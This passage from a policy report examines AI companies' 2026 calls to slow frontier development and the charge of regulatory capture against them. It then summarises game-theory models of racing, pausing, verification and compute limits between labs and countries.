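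The METR figure is limited evidence about racing because it comes from one company's models, measured on that company's own code, and a lower loss does not translate directly into more dangerous abilities. Much of the acceleration also came before the July letter, so the figure is not evidence that the calls to slow down failed. Even if companies agreed to halve the new rate, their models would still improve more than three times as fast as they did before 2026.

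Releases also continued. In mid-November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's Astra second. Anthropic was therefore delaying while it was in the lead and had a new product on sale. If Roussel and colleagues' model is right, a leader can do this when it will probably win anyway. A company in third place might find it harder.

### The charge that the leaders gain

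David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were trying to get the government to write rules that protected them from competition. Amodei had expected something like this, and wrote in September that people had accused his company of it before.

Parts of the charge are plausible. Risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue, but they could overwhelm a start-up if the law applied to it. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This amounts to saying that developers would keep their relative positions, which benefits whoever is ahead.

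Anthropic had also taken positions that would hold back cheaper competitors. Willison notes that it did not sign a letter that summer supporting open-weight models. Three days later it published a response in which Amodei denied ever wanting to ban such models but called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one, is one of the main ways a company that is behind can catch up at low cost. Amodei gave security reasons, such as cyberattacks and the danger of authoritarian governments building more powerful models. A crackdown would help Anthropic's sales whether or not those reasons are good.

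The charge fits the proposed speed limit less well, because a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one would most constrain the company with the best model. A company that is behind has less to lose by waiting, and might not have to wait at all if the law covered only the most capable models. Unilaterally delaying a training run is even harder to explain as an attempt to hold back competitors, because it gives them six weeks to catch up. A critic could answer that six weeks is a small delay to accept in return for influence over the law.

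Self-interest also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary or that the rules would fail. American chemical companies supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly to protect their sales, and the treaty still restricted the weapons. Companies may show restraint for longer when it is profitable than when it depends on a chief executive's conscience. But Sacks's objection does undermine treating these appeals as proof of what the executives believe, because a leader who did not fear AI at all might still welcome some of the rules.

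Other critics thought the plans too weak. Downes doubted that the September measures would address the danger Amodei described. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This objection matters for a law based on pacing, because a slower pace helps only if researchers can solve the safety problems in the extra time.

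### What caused the change

The July incident is the event most likely to have changed minds in the companies. Altman said it had affected him, and Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons. Both men were describing a danger from their own kind of product, which companies rarely do willingly. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, though its organisers may well have started collecting names before that.

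If so, the incident worked as a "warning shot". The companies' response looks more like what the RAND model implies for an early accident than like Tan's prediction that a late one changes little, but it was much weaker than the model implies. The accident led four chief executives to endorse slowing down and led to one six-week delay, for which the company gave other reasons.

Amodei's first reason, AI that speeds up its own development, did not depend on any accident and may have mattered more in the long run. The employees had asked specifically about "automated AI development", and they could see how much of their own work AI was doing.

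Pressure from staff and the public probably contributed. Amodei's September essay came days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei also said that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down, who then become much more interested in the practice. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that AI works as intended, and Trump had to reassure communities worried about data centres. In such cases a company may act carefully because it fears losing researchers or customers, largely regardless of how dangerous its leaders privately think AI is.

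Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue in May, and Reuters reported the plans for September talks on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident. The incident therefore cannot have caused the talks, though it may have made a channel for reporting accidents seem more urgent. Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, had already alarmed officials in the spring.

Chinese state media and commentators had another explanation, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). They had an obvious interest in saying so. But a narrower gap between the two countries could have made both governments readier to talk, as it seems to have done for the nuclear powers before 1972, and Goldstein and Salib would expect the same for AI.

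Fear of losing still limited what anyone in either country would offer the other. Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China, Trump did not want guardrails that might end America's lead, and the Chinese commentators expected American controls to tighten and Chinese companies to become more self-sufficient in response. By early December, neither government had publicly offered to build AI more slowly if the other did the same.

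## September to November 2026: models of whether rivals can keep a common pace

Twelve days after Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow down together, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published a model of whether two companies could do so without a government forcing them. In November, the economist Li Gan published two papers, one about competing laboratories and one about a pause agreed between countries.

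### Two firms and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop AI at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more advanced firm is at or below the level safety research has reached, there is no risk of disaster. While it is above that level, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both.

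Three other numbers matter:

- α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress.
- β is the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's progress.
- *r* is the discount rate, or how quickly profit loses value to the firm the later it comes.

Roughly, α measures the prize, β measures the cost of losing, and the hazard measures the shared loss. Because α is always larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

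Suppose that α is 0.5, β is 0.3, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25, with time in years. The firms start level with each other and with safety research, and the hazard is the same however far they get ahead of safety research. If both keep pace with it, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1 a year, and they never face a disaster. Each firm's future profits are then worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or 6.67 times its initial yearly profit.

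If both race, profits grow at a rate of 0.2 a year, but the hazard adds to the discount rate. The value is 1/(0.25 − 0.2 + hazard), which is 10 at a hazard of 0.05 and 4 at a hazard of 0.2. At the lower hazard, both firms are better off racing, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. The model counts only the firms' own profits, though, and everyone else might still prefer that they slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, determine which behaviour can last. In this example, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.25.

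| Hazard per year | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Only pacing |

A hazard of 0.1 means about a 10 percent chance of disaster each year, and 0.25 means about 22 percent. Between these cutoffs, the firms are in something like a coordination game. Both prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if its rival will race regardless. Above 0.25, a firm with a lead benefits from holding at the safe level for a while, even if its rival never slows, because the months of safety are worth more than the part of the lead it gives up.

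A larger α raises both cutoffs, so it takes more danger to stop a race for a bigger prize. Raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the lower cutoff to 0.05 and leaves the upper one unchanged, so pacing becomes possible at hazards where only racing could last before. This happens because each firm's progress now reduces the other's profit more, which makes mutual racing less profitable. But β stands for lost sales, and neither firm can win outright, so the model leaves out the decisive advantage that governments might fear most.

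Faster safety research also favours pacing, because it brings the safe speed closer to full speed, so a firm gives up less by keeping to it. With *g* at 0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.05.

Firms can also wait too long to pause. If the hazard is 0.2 and two evenly matched firms are already beyond the safe level, they will pause to let safety research catch up only if that takes less than about two years. If it takes longer, they do better to keep racing and accept the danger.

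### When progress is hidden

AI companies often have stronger models in their laboratories than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before each firm can see what the other has built. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the delay to build a lead, and it keeps much of the benefit even if its rival races in response.

In the example, pacing can last if the delay is shorter than about 5.9 years at a hazard of 0.2, or about 11 months at a hazard of 0.12. Secrecy therefore threatens pacing most when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above a hazard of 0.25, pacing can last whatever the delay, but joint racing can last too, under a somewhat looser test of stability than the one used for the table.

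Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI would then be useful for more than checking each company's own promises, but only if the rival hears about new capabilities soon after they appear. A redacted report published months later would help less.

A bigger difficulty is that both firms in the model always know how far safety research has got. Real companies don't know where the danger begins, so one that wants to speed up can persuade itself that it hasn't reached it yet. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, every group failed under this kind of uncertainty.

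### Why the size of the danger matters here

In Tan's model, by contrast, the prospect of a bigger catastrophe never makes a player wait to deploy, because each assumes that an equally dangerous rival will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. A leader that slows down reduces the danger immediately, and a rival that catches up may then slow down too.

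Conitzer (2026) illustrates the difference with a simpler game in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* Two players each decide whether to start an AI that improves itself. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, and a single project causes expected damage of *d* to both players. The result depends on how much danger a second project adds. Two projects might be twice as dangerous as one, or no more dangerous if the method either always ends in disaster or never does.

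Conitzer works out both extremes and thinks the truth probably lies between them. The middle row of this table uses the same payoffs for a second project that adds half as much danger as the first.

| Danger added by a second project | Both start and gain | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | *d* below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | never | above 1 |
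| Half as much | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| None | below 1 | never | above 1 | never |

Tan's players are in the bottom row and assume the rival has started, so joining in is their better choice however large the danger *d* is. In the other two rows, a large enough *d* keeps a player out even if the rival has started.

Conitzer compares the bottom row to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well do so too, since a second set won't change whether the house burns down. He finds it odd that both would light candles when both could leave them unlit. His best explanation is habit. The neighbours have always lit tiny candles without harm, and they keep lighting candles when the shops sell only large ones. Similarly, AI developers may expect each other to race with self-improving AI because they have always raced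 with weaker systems. This explanation is a guess about psychology rather than a result of the game, but if it is right, rivals may be able to avoid a race with little more than a shared recognition that the technology has changed.

### Three laboratories and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines how much of a race comes from competition for commercial leadership. Gan models three laboratories as they progress from AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5 percent.

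In the model, one of three laboratories wins a prize worth half the industry's total value. If one laboratory is a year ahead and the other two are level, the leader has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stood to gain.

| | Computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
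|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The numbers in the top row are inputs to the scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and assumed the 50 percent research share. He then adjusted how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival until the laboratories chose to race at that speed. The model therefore shows what incentives would make companies race that fast despite such danger, and doesn't predict a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

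The common rule almost halts development. Development still finishes after 69 months because the laboratories' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Gan chose this pace to maximise the laboratories' joint value, which excludes the benefits of AI to customers and the harm of a catastrophe to everyone else.

Delay helps in the model because safety research continues during it. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard over the whole period by at least 0.0025, the value lost by postponing profit for a month. A laboratory that delays alone removes only a third as much hazard as all three would together, so the joint reduction must be three times as large, or 0.0075, to make up for its postponed profit. The laboratory also loses some of its chance at the prize, which raises the threshold by another 0.075, to 0.0825. A racing laboratory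 therefore refuses a month of delay unless the joint reduction would be at least 33 times the minimum required under a common rule.

The contest for the prize accounts for about 94 percent of the difference between those two requirements. Its share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on which change Gan makes first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each laboratory count the full danger of its own research, the chance falls to 33 percent, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 27 points. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk.

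That average drops to 44 percent when Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. If the starting chance is below about 12 percent, the laboratories would race at least as hard without a prize, because the danger is too small to outweigh what is lost by waiting. So rivalry explains the most when people think the technology is very dangerous and companies hurry anyway.

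In the model, a larger prize makes catastrophe more likely. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, and everything else stays the same, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If it is three-quarters, the laboratories put as much computing power into capability research as the model allows, and the chance rises to 81 percent. These results fit the escalation view, but a greater hazard has the opposite effect because it makes each month of delay more valuable, even to a racing laboratory.

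One surprising remedy in the model is for every laboratory to publish all its findings about capabilities immediately. All three would then slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each laboratory's research would add to a danger it fully shared. Gan admits that real publication comes late, leaves things out and reaches foreign rivals. It could also make any later limit on AI harder to enforce.

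### One laboratory's restraint, and the Accord

If one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the rivals did not react, the chance would still be about 61 percent, because most of the danger comes from the laboratories that are still racing. This fits the AI Futures Project's low estimate of what Anthropic's training delay achieves.

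Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise by all three laboratories to go slowly would fail, since each would gain by speeding up again. In his model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so the others can't respond if it breaks the promise. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and retaliate. How pessimistic to be about voluntary pledges depends largely on which model is more realistic. Companies can change course, but they may not find out in time that a rival has sped up.

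The White House Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because it lets each company set its own speed and a laboratory gains as much from hurrying as before. Its audits might still lead companies to do more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if they also followed a common rule on speed.

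The gap is so wide partly because the racing laboratories respond by spending all of the remaining 75 percent on capability research and nothing on customers. They can do this because laboratories in Gan's model earn nothing from customers along the way. Real companies need that revenue, so the audits might achieve more than they do in the model.

A rule on speed would also have legal problems. Competition law is generally strict about agreements between rivals on prices or output, and even the regular meetings on standards that the Accord calls for may raise competition concerns.

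### Why a pause between countries has a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it learns mostly by copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

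Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months after one year of honest compliance, and in 5.7 months after two years. The visible gap between the two countries' AI hasn't changed, but the leader has less than half as much time to discover a secret project and restart its own AI development.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 1 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. A country that watches its rival cheat and does nothing gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts and both return to the open race, so each gets 1. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent.

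Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding the race. At the price Gan assumes, that amount pays for a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and from then on policing the agreement costs more than the agreement is worth. Even before then, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three.

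Changes to the example move the date a long way:

| Change | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | it cannot begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | month 25.5 |

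The stakes also affect how long the agreement lasts. Each country's payoffs include a value of 4 for controlling the technology. If this value rises to 6, then by Gan's formulas inspectors need 8.6 months and the agreement ends at about month 12, so a bigger prize shortens the agreement. If the chance of catastrophe in an open race is 45 percent instead of 40, inspectors need only 5.8 months and the agreement lasts almost until month 24, because the shared loss is bigger.

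But the shared loss can become too large to deter cheating. If an open race is more than about 53 percent likely to end in catastrophe, a government that catches its rival cheating is better off letting the rival win than restarting a race that would probably kill everyone. The rival knows this, so the threat to restart no longer deters it, and the situation becomes the game of chicken that Jervis described.

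Gan runs into the problem when he uses the risks from his own scenario, where a race is 80 percent likely to end in catastrophe. An agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 of the pause, when safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. The model doesn't cover how the two countries would get through the first six months.

Closely matched countries have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement in the example could not begin. Close rivals may have more reason to want a truce, as Goldstein and Salib argued, but would find it harder to police. Halving the cost of inspections would make an agreement possible again.

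Gan says he has no evidence to guide his choice of national payoffs, so the dates matter less than whether each change moves them earlier or later. The example also counts the follower as the winner once it passes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader restarts when the planned three-year pause ends and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If only finishing first counts, the temptation to cheat is weaker than the example assumes.

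Growing computing power limits how long a pause can last, so a limit on new chips would extend that time or remove the deadline. This matters for long pauses such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China would stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

### What inspectors would have to check

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of MIRI asks whether governments that come to want limits on AI will still be able to impose them. Under the plan he analyses, countries would ban training runs above a set limit on computing power. They would also move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that would make the limit useless.

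The plan focuses on training because inspectors can see that stage most easily. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model. The owner of a dangerous model also has no reliable way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Training leaves many copies across different machines, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

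Inspectors could look for hidden data centres with satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales. New chips could report their own location and stop working if someone disabled the reporting. Inside a known data centre, devices would have to distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing what the owner is working on. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could check that nobody had interfered with these devices. If neither side trusted the devices, both could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the AI services their economies already use.

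Much of this technology exists only as prototypes, and it would have to resist attack by a determined state. A government may also refuse to let a rival inside its military data centres, even if it has nothing to hide. This is the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Gan's model leaves this conflict out because its inspections cost only money.

Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks under the START treaties despite deep distrust. This is a fair precedent for what enemies can accept, but by the time they signed START I, neither side could still hope to gain a decisive lead.

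### How progress can remove the means of control

A limit on computing power gets weaker as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In two years, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 at the slow end of that range and about 28 at the fast end, few enough for a small company to keep in one room. Spreading training across many small sites would weaken the limit too.

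Restricting research could slow this down, and Barnett thinks it might be feasible while fairly few people can advance the field. Governments could interview them regularly and notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. This stops working if AI can do the research itself, which the leading companies are trying to achieve.

Politics may also make a common pace harder to keep. As AI improves, more businesses and armies depend on it, more people like using it, and the companies that make it can afford more lobbying. A war between the United States and China would end any talks about inspections and give both countries a stronger motive to develop AI quickly.

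More capable AI can therefore make governments want limits more but leave them less able to enforce them. The pause in Gan's model has a similar problem, because growing computing power shortens the time available to respond to cheating. So does the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that get too far ahead of safety research no longer find it worth waiting.

The means of control can also improve. Chips that report their location might help verify AI agreements, as satellites did for nuclear arms control. A few factories still make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett describes ways governments could lose control but does not estimate how likely each is, and he accepts that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies.

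He therefore wants governments to start early by tracking chips, limiting chip-making equipment to a few countries and funding research on monitoring devices. These steps don't commit anyone to a halt, and he expects them to cost relatively little now, but leaders who don't yet want to limit AI would have to fund the ability to do so.
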